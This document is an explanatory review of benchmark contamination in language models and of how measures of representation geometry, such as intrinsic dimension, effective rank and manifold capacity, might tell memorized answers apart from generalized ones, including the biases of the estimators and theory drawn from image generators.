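# Representation geometry as a signal of memorization or generalization in AI evaluations

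## What contamination is, and why internal representations might reveal it

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test items, or close versions of them, in an AI model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and it measures ability only to the extent that the questions are new to the model. Researchers usually look for contamination by searching the training data, which most companies keep private, or by studying what the model writes. In a smaller line of work, researchers study the model's internal representations, which are the long lists of numbers it converts text into before it produces an answer. They test whether these numbers have a different geometry when the model recalls an answer than when it works one out.

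SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, shows how the problem arises. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. The model receives a project's code and a description of an issue, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. One reason was problems with the tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not reliably solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

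The rest concerned contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for knowledge of each task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change and its line numbers. The two faults compound each other because some tests require details that the task description omits, and a model trained on the fix already has those details. OpenAI found evidence that exposure made success more likely, but didn't estimate how many points it added. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8. It withdrew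 the advice because about 30% of the tasks were broken, not because of contamination.

### How test items get into training data

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the field has no agreed definition of contamination. Much of the disagreement is over how close a training text must be to a test item to count. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, lists four routes to contamination: training on the item itself, a paraphrase of it, the document the item's writer took it from, and later discussion of the benchmark.

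Verbatim copies of test items still end up in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. One of its training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since corrected the error.

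Paraphrases are harder to catch. The usual filter checks for n-gram overlap, meaning a shared run of *n* consecutive words or word pieces, and rewording breaks the run. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give the example of a school arithmetic problem about ducks, in which "lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "produce 16 eggs each day". They trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on a reworded copy of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model's score rose from 54.8 to 85.9, and the overlap filter did not flag the reworded copy. The contamination was deliberate and heavy, with 16 passes over the whole test.

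Spiesberger and colleagues looked for accidental contamination by counting "semantic duplicates", training texts that differ in wording from a test item but pose the same task or supply the insight that solves it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of their problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

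The SWE-bench case illustrates the source-document route. One task's tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which is in the public release notes. A human programmer who knew Django well might have remembered this too, so it is debatable whether this is contamination or ordinary knowledge. Discussion of a benchmark raises the same difficulty, since a blog post that works through a test question also teaches the subject.

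### Stored items, used items and familiar formats

A model can see test items during training without scoring higher on them. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) distinguished *memorization*, in which the model has stored an item, from *exploitation*, in which the stored item improves its performance on the task. They trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled examples from a sentiment test, such as a film review followed by its rating. The mixture included only half of the test items. They measured memorization as the difference in performance between the two halves when the model had to fill in a hidden rating, and exploitation as the difference after they had trained the model further on the actual task.

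With 200 copies of each item in the mixture, memorization reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. With 100 copies in a larger body of clean text, memorization was 15% and exploitation under 1%. When the test items came early in training, exploitation exceeded measured memorization. These models were small by today's standards, and the exact figures probably do not apply to larger ones. But the distinction between memorization and exploitation still applies, so detecting that a model stored a test item is not enough to prove that its score is inflated.

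A score can also rise without the model storing any test items, if it learns to match a familiar format by rote. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both that half and the held-out half, but stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective stories. They call this *shallow generalization*. The detective stories are a weak control, because Olmo 3 scores near chance on them and might have shown no gain regardless of what it had learned. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates did raise the score on a related benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

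Format-matching is easiest to see when the format is misleading. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models new questions that looked like riddles but had plain, literal answers. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro still looked for a clever reading in more than a third of them. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found something similar with Codeforces problems. The original wording prompted a model to start writing contest code in 38.7% of cases. It answered 18.4% of those correctly, compared with 27.2% of the rest. Harder problems may have prompted more code, which would explain part of the difference. On a conventional test, where the format fits, the same habit would raise the model's score.

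Pattern-matching and reasoning are not opposites. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday questions about cause and effect. Small changes in wording led both groups to make mistakes, often on the same kinds of question.

### Why behaviour alone is ambiguous

If a model is given the first half of an item and produces the second half, that is only weak evidence that it stored the item, as *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) explains. Suppose the training data contained the question "What is 2^100?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that reproduces the answer may have stored it, or it may be able to multiply.

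For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the passages it could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them. The deletion had removed only exact copies, and the researchers found a near-copy still in the data for every one of these completed passages they checked. When they deleted anything sharing even five consecutive word pieces with a passage, the new model could still complete about 1%. As deletion became stricter, the passages it could still complete were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

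The same output can have different origins. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts reproduced text into recitation of passages that occur many times in the training data, reconstruction of predictable templates, and recollection of rare passages that fit neither description. A model can reconstruct a passage perfectly even if it wasn't in the training data. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) avoids this ambiguity by using phrases such as "play it by ear", whose last word can't be inferred from a general rule, but few test questions have this property.

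Morris and colleagues offer a definition that takes the general rule out. They compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the data, and count as *unintended memorization* only the information that the reference lacks. For a text *x* the estimate in bits is

log₂ ( *p*_model(*x*) / *p*_reference(*x*) ), or zero if that is negative,

where *p* is the probability each model assigns to the text. If the model gives a sentence a probability of 1/4 and the reference gives it 1/1,024, the model holds 8 bits about that sentence in particular. For 2^100 a good reference is also confident, and the count falls to about zero. The result depends on the choice of reference, and for a commercial model with undisclosed training data an outsider has no obviously right one.

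A drop in accuracy when a question is reworded is also ambiguous evidence of contamination, because some of these drops come from sensitivity to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail a question in its original wording but answer a paraphrase correctly, which memorization of test items cannot explain.

### What a model's representations are

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an update for every token, drawing on the tokens before it, and adds the update to that token's vector. The running total is the *residual stream*:

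vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + update from layer ℓ.

Here, *hidden state*, *activation* and *representation* all mean the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. Because each position draws on all the tokens before it, the vector at the last token of a question can serve as a summary of the whole question.

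A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A set of such vectors, such as one for each token of a text or one for each item of a test, forms a *point cloud* with a measurable shape. The *manifold hypothesis* holds that real data lie near a curved surface, called a manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a place on Earth's surface has three coordinates in space, but latitude and longitude are enough to locate it. A cloud's *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which it varies along the manifold.

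The hope is that stored answers and worked-out answers produce differently shaped clouds of representations. If a model solves many problems by one rule, their representations might line up along the few quantities the rule uses. If it has stored each answer separately, each item needs something to distinguish it from its neighbours, and the common structure might break up. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, observed something similar. They trained small transformers on an invented language in which a class M word always came before a class N word, and a class P word before a class Q word. They then fed in artificial vectors from the straight line between the average M word and the average P word, where no real word lay.

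Early in training, vectors near the M end led the model to predict N, vectors near the P end led it to predict Q, and the prediction changed smoothly in between. In the largest of the three networks, this pattern was in place by step 300, had begun to break down by step 76,000, and was gone by the end of training at step 500,000. By then, the model gave N little probability even at the exact centre of the M words, although its predictions after real M words were still mostly right. The geometry had changed far more than the behaviour on familiar words. But these networks had a vocabulary of only 250 words and were trained on 8,000 short sequences, repeated long after the repetition had stopped being useful. A commercial model is trained on most of its text only a few times.

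Evidence from inside the model would be useful even if it were weaker than this. A gap in accuracy between old and new questions shows that something is wrong, and, as Braun argues, representations could provide independent evidence about the cause. But it isn't obvious how memorization should change the shape of the representations. Those of memorized items might scatter, raising the dimension of the cloud they form, or each might shrink to a tight point and lower it.

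### Item, dataset or task

Claims about contamination detectors often run together three different questions.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) defines membership inference as deciding which of a set of candidate texts a developer used to train a model. This is hard for large models. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to do it reliably on an average text.

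Testing whether a dataset was in the training data means estimating the proportion of its items that the model saw. *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (Choi, Khanov and colleagues, 2025) defines this proportion as λ, so a benchmark of 100 items with 40 seen has λ = 0.4. A signal too faint to judge one item can still be detectable across thousands. Choi and colleagues look for this signal in representation geometry. They expect further training on a benchmark to shift the distances between unseen items more than those between seen ones.

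*Does the model generalize on this task?* Answering either of the other questions does not answer this one. A model may have been trained on 2^100 and still be able to multiply. Olmo 3 was not trained on the held-out half of MuSR, but its 20-point gain there may reflect little more than practice with the format.

For the item question, the usual measure of success is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen seen item a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Suppose three seen items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three unseen items score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The seen item at 0.9 scores higher than all three unseen items, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The seen item therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 78%. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUC doesn't show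 why the scores differ. If every seen item dates from 2022 and every unseen one from 2024, a detector that only detects the date will have an AUC of 100%.

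## How the shape of representations is measured

Dimension is a property of a point cloud, not of a whole model, so a researcher has to choose which vectors go into the cloud before measuring it. That choice affects whether the result can help answer a question about an item, a dataset or a task.

### Which points form the cloud

The smallest cloud in common use consists of the token vectors of one text at one layer. *Less is More* (2025), a study of how training changes dimension, pools the tokens of 7,000 texts and samples 60,000 of those tokens. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the last token of each text, so each text gives one point. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) studies image classifiers and makes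 a separate cloud for each class, so all pictures of cats would form one cloud.

| Points in the cloud | What the shape describes | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of one text | How the vectors vary within that text | Does the model process this item unusually? |
| Tokens pooled from a dataset | The range of vectors that this kind of text produces | Has training changed how the model represents this dataset? |
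| One vector per item | How the items lie relative to one another | Do the items of a test share a common structure, or do they scatter? |
| Items of one class | How much items with the same label vary | Does the model group items by this label? |
| Starting vectors of the whole vocabulary | How the model arranges tokens before it has any context | None about a test, because the cloud contains no test items |

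Measurements of the same model can differ considerably depending on which vectors are compared. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, compared the last-token vectors of different prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and found an average similarity of around 0.2, which changed little from layer to layer. Earlier researchers had found that similarity rises across the layers of Llama, but they had compared tokens of the same prompt. The two results are compatible because information passes between tokens of the same prompt at every layer, making their vectors more alike, whereas separate prompts don't influence each other.

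Some clouds of vectors mix two kinds of variation, which a single estimate of dimension can't separate. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects one vector at each step of a model's writing as it solves school mathematics problems. The cloud's spread therefore comes partly from differences between problems and partly from progress through each solution.

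### TwoNN: dimension from two neighbours

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In *d* dimensions the factor is 2^*d*. Nearest-neighbour estimators use this rule to infer *d* from the distances between points.

The most widely used is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, let *r*₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, *r*₂ the distance to its second nearest, and μ = *r*₂/*r*₁. Suppose the points are about equally dense throughout this small region. Now draw a ball around the point that reaches exactly to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour lies somewhere inside, and every part of the ball is equally likely to contain it. The ratio μ is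 greater than some number *x* exactly when the nearest neighbour falls inside a smaller ball of radius *r*₂/*x*. The smaller ball has a fraction (1/*x*)^*d* of the volume, so

P(μ > *x*) = *x*^(−*d*).

The ratio of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours follows a Pareto law whose exponent is the dimension. The law doesn't depend on the density of the points, so the method works even when some regions are crowded and others sparse, as long as the density changes little between a point and its second neighbour. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points on a two-dimensional sheet, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

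Under this law the logarithm of μ averages 1/*d*, which gives the estimate for *N* points:

*d* = *N* / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_*N*).

For five points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0, the natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.262, 0.405 and 0.693. These add up to about 1.64, so the estimate is 5/1.64, or 3.05. Without the point whose ratio is 2.0, it would be 4/0.945, or 4.23. Five points are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example also shows how much the largest ratios affect the result.

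Facco and colleagues reduce that influence by fitting a line. They sort the ratios, let *F* be the share of ratios up to a given μ, and plot −log(1 − *F*) against log μ. The points should fall on a straight line through the origin with slope *d*. They leave the largest 10% of ratios out of the fit, which changed the estimate from 14.09 to 13.91 for 2,500 points spread evenly in a 14-dimensional cube, but from 6.05 to 22.16 for a 20-dimensional cloud with many far-flung points.

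### Using more neighbours

The maximum-likelihood estimator, or MLE, of Levina and Bickel extends the same reasoning to *k* neighbours. In the form that Schulte and Rügamer give, the estimate at one point is

*d*(point) = (*k* − 1) / [log(*r*_*k*/*r*₁) + log(*r*_*k*/*r*₂) + … + log(*r*_*k*/*r*_(*k*−1))].

With *k* = 2 this is 1/log μ, so TwoNN is a special case. Taking a plain average of the estimates at separate points would give too high a result. In the example above, the five estimates are 10.5, 5.5, 3.8, 2.5 and 1.4, which average 4.7. MacKay and Ghahramani showed that the right method is to average the reciprocals and invert the result, as *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) explains. For the five points, this gives 3.05 again.

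A larger *k* averages out more noise, but the density has to stay roughly constant over a wider region. Gride, an estimator from *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021), compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the fourth with the second or the 64th with the 32nd. It is more robust to noise than TwoNN, and it shows how the estimate changes with distance. *Less is More* estimates a *local* dimension for each token by running TwoNN on only the token's 128 nearest neighbours.

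### Persistent homology dimension

Persistent homology describes how the pieces of a cloud join up as points are linked over increasing distances. The distances at which separate pieces merge are the edge lengths of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects every point. The total length of this tree grows roughly as *n*^(1 − 1/*d*), where *n* is the number of points and *d* is the cloud's dimension. For points on a curve, *d* = 1 and adding points hardly changes the length. For points on a flat sheet, *d* = 2 and quadrupling the number of points makes the tree about twice as long. Researchers estimate *d* by measuring how fast the length grows across samples of several sizes.

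*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) credits Schweinhart with connecting this measure to box dimension, which describes how the number of boxes needed to cover a shape grows as the boxes shrink. The spanning-tree estimator does not assume the Pareto law, which can be an advantage. *IdEst* (2026) gives an example using evenly spaced points along a helix, which is a one-dimensional curve. As points were added, a spanning-tree estimate converged to 1, while the TwoNN estimate grew without limit. Each point on an evenly spaced curve has a neighbour on either side at almost the same distance, so μ is close to 1, which produces a high TwoNN estimate. Real representations are rarely so regular, but the example shows that TwoNN can fail even on noiseless data.

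### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

Linear measures describe how a cloud's variance spreads across straight directions. The covariance matrix of a cloud has one *eigenvalue* for each of a set of perpendicular directions, equal to the variance along that direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives a share *p*. Li and colleagues define RankMe, or effective rank, as the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

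RankMe = exp( −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* ).

Suppose a cloud's variance is split among four directions in shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23, or about 0.94, and its exponential is about 2.6. Four equal shares would give exactly 4. So the first cloud extends in four directions, but its variance is about as spread out as if it were split equally among 2.6 directions.

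"RankMe" refers to two formulas. The original, from *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), computes the shares from singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the same cloud has an effective rank of about 3.6. Two papers may therefore report different RankMe values for identical data. Garrido and colleagues developed the measure for image models and computed it from 25,600 samples.

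Li and colleagues also fit a power law to the eigenvalues, in which the *i*-th largest is proportional to *i*^(−α). A larger α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With α = 1, the first four eigenvalues are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and those four alone would have an effective rank of 3.5. With α = 2, the proportions are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and the effective rank is 2.4.

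Linear and neighbour-based measures can give different dimensions for the same cloud of points, and both can be correct. Points around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle is enough to locate each of them. Their effective rank is 2, because a linear measure counts the straight directions that the curve extends in, and a circle extends equally in two.

A few high-variance directions can also largely determine the effective rank. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that a handful of directions carry most of the variance in token embeddings, the starting vectors of a model's vocabulary. If one direction has 97% of the variance and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.2, even if everything that distinguishes one item from another lies in the smaller three. In OLMo-2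 7B, an open model, the directions that contribute most to the effective rank were almost irrelevant to its answers on SciQ, a science quiz. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the model's representations, its accuracy went from 97.0% to 96.6%, whereas keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%.

### Manifold capacity, radius and dimension

If the items have class labels, a researcher can measure how easily a flat surface, or plane, separates the classes. For example, if a plane fits between the vectors for cats and those for dogs, a linear rule can tell the two classes apart. With many classes, the researcher randomly assigns each class to one of two groups and checks whether a plane separates the groups. *Manifold capacity* is the largest number of classes *P* for which such a plane usually exists, divided by the number of coordinates *N* in each vector.

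*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) works out the capacity at two extremes, and real classes fall between them. The capacity is 2 when each class is a single point, and 2/(1 + 2*D*) when each class extends without limit in *D* directions, because the plane then has to run parallel to all of those directions. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a plane could split 8,192 single points, but only about 390 classes that each extend in ten directions.

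Chung and colleagues describe each cloud using *anchor points*, representative points that determine where the best separating plane can go. These points shift as the random assignment changes. *Manifold radius* is their typical distance from the cloud's centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. *Manifold dimension* is the number of directions over which they spread. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes radius more plainly as the ratio of noise to signal, and dimension as the freedom of variation within a class.

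A smaller radius or dimension makes the classes easier to separate, but the two effects are not equal. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) gives the capacity for large balls of radius *R* and dimension *D* as about (1 + 1/*R*²)/*D*. Halving the dimension doubles the capacity, whereas shrinking the radius from 10 to 5 raises it by only 3%. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes an extended framework, GLUE, that also measures whether the centres of different classes point in similar directions and whether the classes vary along parallel lines. Both kinds of alignment lower the capacity. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses a version with a further term for excessive compression.

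The lowest possible capacity depends on the number of examples per class. Stephenson and colleagues used 50, and 50 unrelated points are as hard to keep together as 50 separate classes, so the minimum was 2/50, or 0.04. Researchers therefore have to compare classes with equal numbers of examples. Capacity also depends on the labels, since regrouping the same vectors under different labels changes it. This makes the measure useful in experiments on labelled data, but awkward for a benchmark of free-form questions, which has no obvious classes. A tight, well-separated cloud also doesn't show whether the network learned to group its members by a shared feature or one at a time.

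### Errors from sample size, noise and spacing

Researchers can test an estimator on an artificial set of points whose dimension they know. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 slightly noisy points placed on spheres of one to eight dimensions within a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times the true dimension, and for a true dimension of 1 the estimate was 18.7. The paper had set a 50% error limit in advance, so it drew no conclusions from any of its dimension measurements, which is a stricter standard than most papers apply. A multiple-choice question usually has far fewer than 500 tokens, so estimates from the tokens of a single test item are especially doubtful.

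In high dimensions, the estimates are too low instead. Schulte and Rügamer found that TwoNN and MLE underestimate the true dimension by more as it rises. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, also reports underestimates on artificial data. Together, the two errors narrow the range of estimates, because small noisy clouds appear more complex than they are and high-dimensional ones appear simpler.

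Neighbourhood size is another source of error. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) tested three estimators on 15,000 points from a 100-dimensional cloud. With very small neighbourhoods the results were unstable, with one estimator too low and another too high, and MLE had a substantial downward bias. The main experiments used neighbourhoods of 1,000 points and compared only the patterns across layers and kinds of text, because the estimators disagreed on the values themselves.

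A larger sample doesn't always give a better estimate of dimension. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat sheet and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave the expected answer of 2. With larger samples the estimate rose, because neighbouring points were so close together that the noise was no longer small by comparison. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on samples of different sizes and looking for a range where it holds steady. In contamination work, a clean set of 5,000 items and a suspect set of 500 can differ in estimated dimension solely because of their sizes.

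### Duplicates and short vectors

If a point has an exact duplicate, *r*₁ is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the estimate for the whole cloud drops to zero. Duplicates are common in clouds of tokens. For example, two texts that start with the same token produce the same vector for that token, because neither has any earlier context. *Less is More* removes duplicates before measuring, and Quemy discards the affected ratios.

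Near-copies remain after both of these steps. If one item in the five-point example is a light rewording of another, so that a ratio of 2.0 becomes 100, the estimated dimension falls from 3.05 to 0.90. Dropping the largest ratios would help if there were only a few such pairs, but many benchmarks generate questions from templates. A test full of close variants can have a low estimated dimension even in a model that has never seen it.

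Quemy found that some tokens in large models have unusually short embedding vectors, which inflate the estimated dimension. In a high-dimensional space, two ordinary vectors of length ρ lie about 1.4ρ apart, while a very short vector is only about ρ away from all of them. The two nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are then both short vectors at nearly the same distance. The ratio of those distances is close to 1, which produces a very high estimate.

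The effect was large enough to create a false trend. Earlier work had found that the dimension of the embeddings rises with model size in Pythia, a family of open models, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Quemy reproduced those figures, but when he removed the shortest 10% of the vectors, the estimates fell to between about 10 and 17 at every size. Removing a random 10% raised them slightly. Scaling all vectors to the same length also eliminated the trend. These results concern the vocabulary table, not the later layers, but vectors much shorter than the rest could distort any estimate based on Euclidean neighbours in the same way.

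### What the estimates track across layers

Many studies report that estimated dimension rises over a network's early layers and falls over the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension can't be rising. Their proof relies on nearly all network layers being *Lipschitz*, meaning that a layer can stretch the distance between two points by no more than a fixed factor. Such a layer can't spread a line out into a sheet, so dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer. Yet the estimates still rose when they ran Gride on representations of 10,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models.

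They add that a language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible inputs are a countable set of token sequences. The vectors it can produce are therefore a set of separate points, which has a mathematical dimension of zero.

The estimates are still meaningful despite both results, because a practical estimate always refers to some scale. Facco and colleagues' noisy sheet has a dimension of 2 at large scales and a higher dimension at small ones. If a layer stretches the sheet's slight thickness until it is comparable to the gaps between points, the estimate rises even though the underlying dimension has not changed. This explains the rising curve, but it also means that the estimate then describes the spacing of one sample rather than the number of variables the model uses.

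Schulte and Rügamer's own explanation is also about spacing. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios shrink towards 1. The resulting curve of estimated dimension closely resembles that of the entropy of the eigenvalues, which RankMe is based on. They suggest treating estimated dimension as a sign of how widely variance is spread across directions, and reporting an entropy measure alongside it.

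A contamination detector could still use such a number, even if it isn't the true dimension, as long as it differs reliably between seen and unseen items. But the topic, length and wording of the items also affect their spacing, so evaluators first have to rule these out as causes of the difference.

### Do representations lie on a manifold?

All neighbour-based estimates assume that the point cloud looks locally like a smooth surface of some fixed dimension. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this assumption on the vocabularies of four open models. Around each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a given radius. On a smooth manifold, the logarithm of the count rises linearly with the logarithm of the radius, and the slope is the dimension. If the slope changed significantly as the radius grew, they rejected the manifold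 hypothesis for that token.

The test rejected roughly one token in a thousand: 68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B, and, out of about 32,000 each, 40 in Mistral 7B and 33 in Llemma 7B. Tokens that were not rejected may still violate the hypothesis being tested. Robinson and colleagues also found that dimension varied widely between tokens. At small radii in GPT-2, the median was 389, with a quarter of tokens at 20 or below and a quarter at 531 or above. They took this variation as evidence that the vocabulary is not a manifold, which would have the same dimension everywhere.

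Quemy reran their test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens and found that most of the variation in dimension was an artefact of the short vectors. Without those vectors, the median dimension at small radii fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. The number of rejected tokens fell only from three to two, so a few tokens do seem to lie at irregular spots.

Test items pass through many layers, and their representations there may be smoother. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) proposes that the vectors after the first layer lie on a smooth manifold. In six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the paper estimates the manifold's dimension at only 1% to 3% of the number of entries in each vector, and it reports curvature consistent with a smooth surface. These findings are weaker evidence than passing a test that could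 have rejected the idea, and the dimension estimates come from TwoNN and MLE and are subject to those methods' biases.

### Why values don't carry over between models

If one model has an effective rank of 300 and another has 600, we can't infer much about which has compressed its data more. RankMe can't exceed the length of the vectors, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues' decay exponent avoids this problem, but not those caused by differences in tokenizers and baseline geometry. Models with different tokenizers cut the same text into different pieces, so the number of points changes. Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine similarity between prompts of around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral but around 0.8 in Pythia. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare different runs of the same training method.

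The choice of layer matters even within one model. Schulte and Rügamer leave the final layer out of most of their plots because a normalization step there changes the vectors drastically. Li and colleagues take most of their measurements at that layer, as does *Less is More*.

Some measures depend on features of a model that have no effect on its behaviour. Rotating all of a model's hidden vectors and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate leaves every output unchanged. It also preserves distances and covariance eigenvalues, so it does not affect TwoNN or RankMe. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) examined a method that rotation does affect, which decides how many directions are significant by shuffling each coordinate separately and comparing the eigenvalues before and after. With the observed eigenvalues held fixed, rotation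 changed the number of significant directions for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. In the full procedure, which used such counts to judge whether a text contained the evidence for an answer, rotation reversed a median of 26% of the judgements.

The safest comparisons change only the texts and keep the model, the layer and the number of points fixed. Researchers can also keep the texts fixed and compare a model before and after further training, as Choi and colleagues do with their kernel divergence score. Because the architecture and tokenizer stay the same, each vector in the original model has an exact counterpart in the retrained one.

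## What theory predicts when a model memorizes

The most detailed theory of how memorization affects dimension comes from research on image generators, and it predicts that memorization lowers the dimension. Most of this research concerns *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images. They generate a new image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. An image is a list of numbers, so it is a point in space. In this theory, the point cloud consists of the images a model can generate, not its hidden vectors.

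### The manifold memorization hypothesis

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari et al., 2024) compares two manifolds. The true manifold contains every image the source of the training data could produce, and the model's manifold contains every image the model can generate. The local dimension at an image is the number of independent ways the image can change and stay on the manifold. For example, a picture of a face can change in lighting or angle and still be a picture of a face. Each independent constraint removes one of these ways, so an image made of *d* numbers that must satisfy ℓ independent constraints has a local dimension of *d* − ℓ.

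Their *manifold memorization hypothesis* holds that a model has memorized an image when its manifold contains the image but has too low a dimension there. This can happen in two ways:

- In *overfitting-driven memorization*, the model's dimension is lower than the true one. The model has failed to learn some of the ways in which such images vary.
- In *data-driven memorization*, the model's dimension is low because the true dimension is low. The model has learned the source correctly and still reproduces particular images.

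In the extreme case, the model's manifold has dimension zero near a training example. Suppose real images near that example vary in two independent ways, but the model can only reproduce the example exactly. This part of the model's manifold is then a single point. If the model instead reproduces a picture's layout but varies its colours, the dimension is above zero but still lower than that of the real data. A test that measures the distance to the nearest training image can miss such a partial copy, because changing the colours moves the image a long way in pixel space.

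Duplicated training images lead to data-driven memorization. Two independent draws from a smoothly spread source would almost never be identical. If exact repeats occur, the source must assign a positive probability to the repeated image, and Ross and colleagues prove that the true dimension at that image is zero. Even a model that learned the source perfectly would keep producing the image. Comparing the model's fit to training and test data would not reveal this memorization, and better generalization would not prevent it. The simplest fix is to remove the duplicates.

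### Evidence from toy data and image generators

Ross and colleagues first tested the hypothesis in two dimensions. Their 100 training points lay either on a circle, where the true dimension is 1, or exactly at its centre, where it is 0. One point lay alone on a sparse stretch of the circle. The model produced near-copies of it, and the estimated dimension there was about 0, the same as the true dimension at the centre. The model's dimension alone therefore couldn't distinguish overfitting from a faithful copy of the source.

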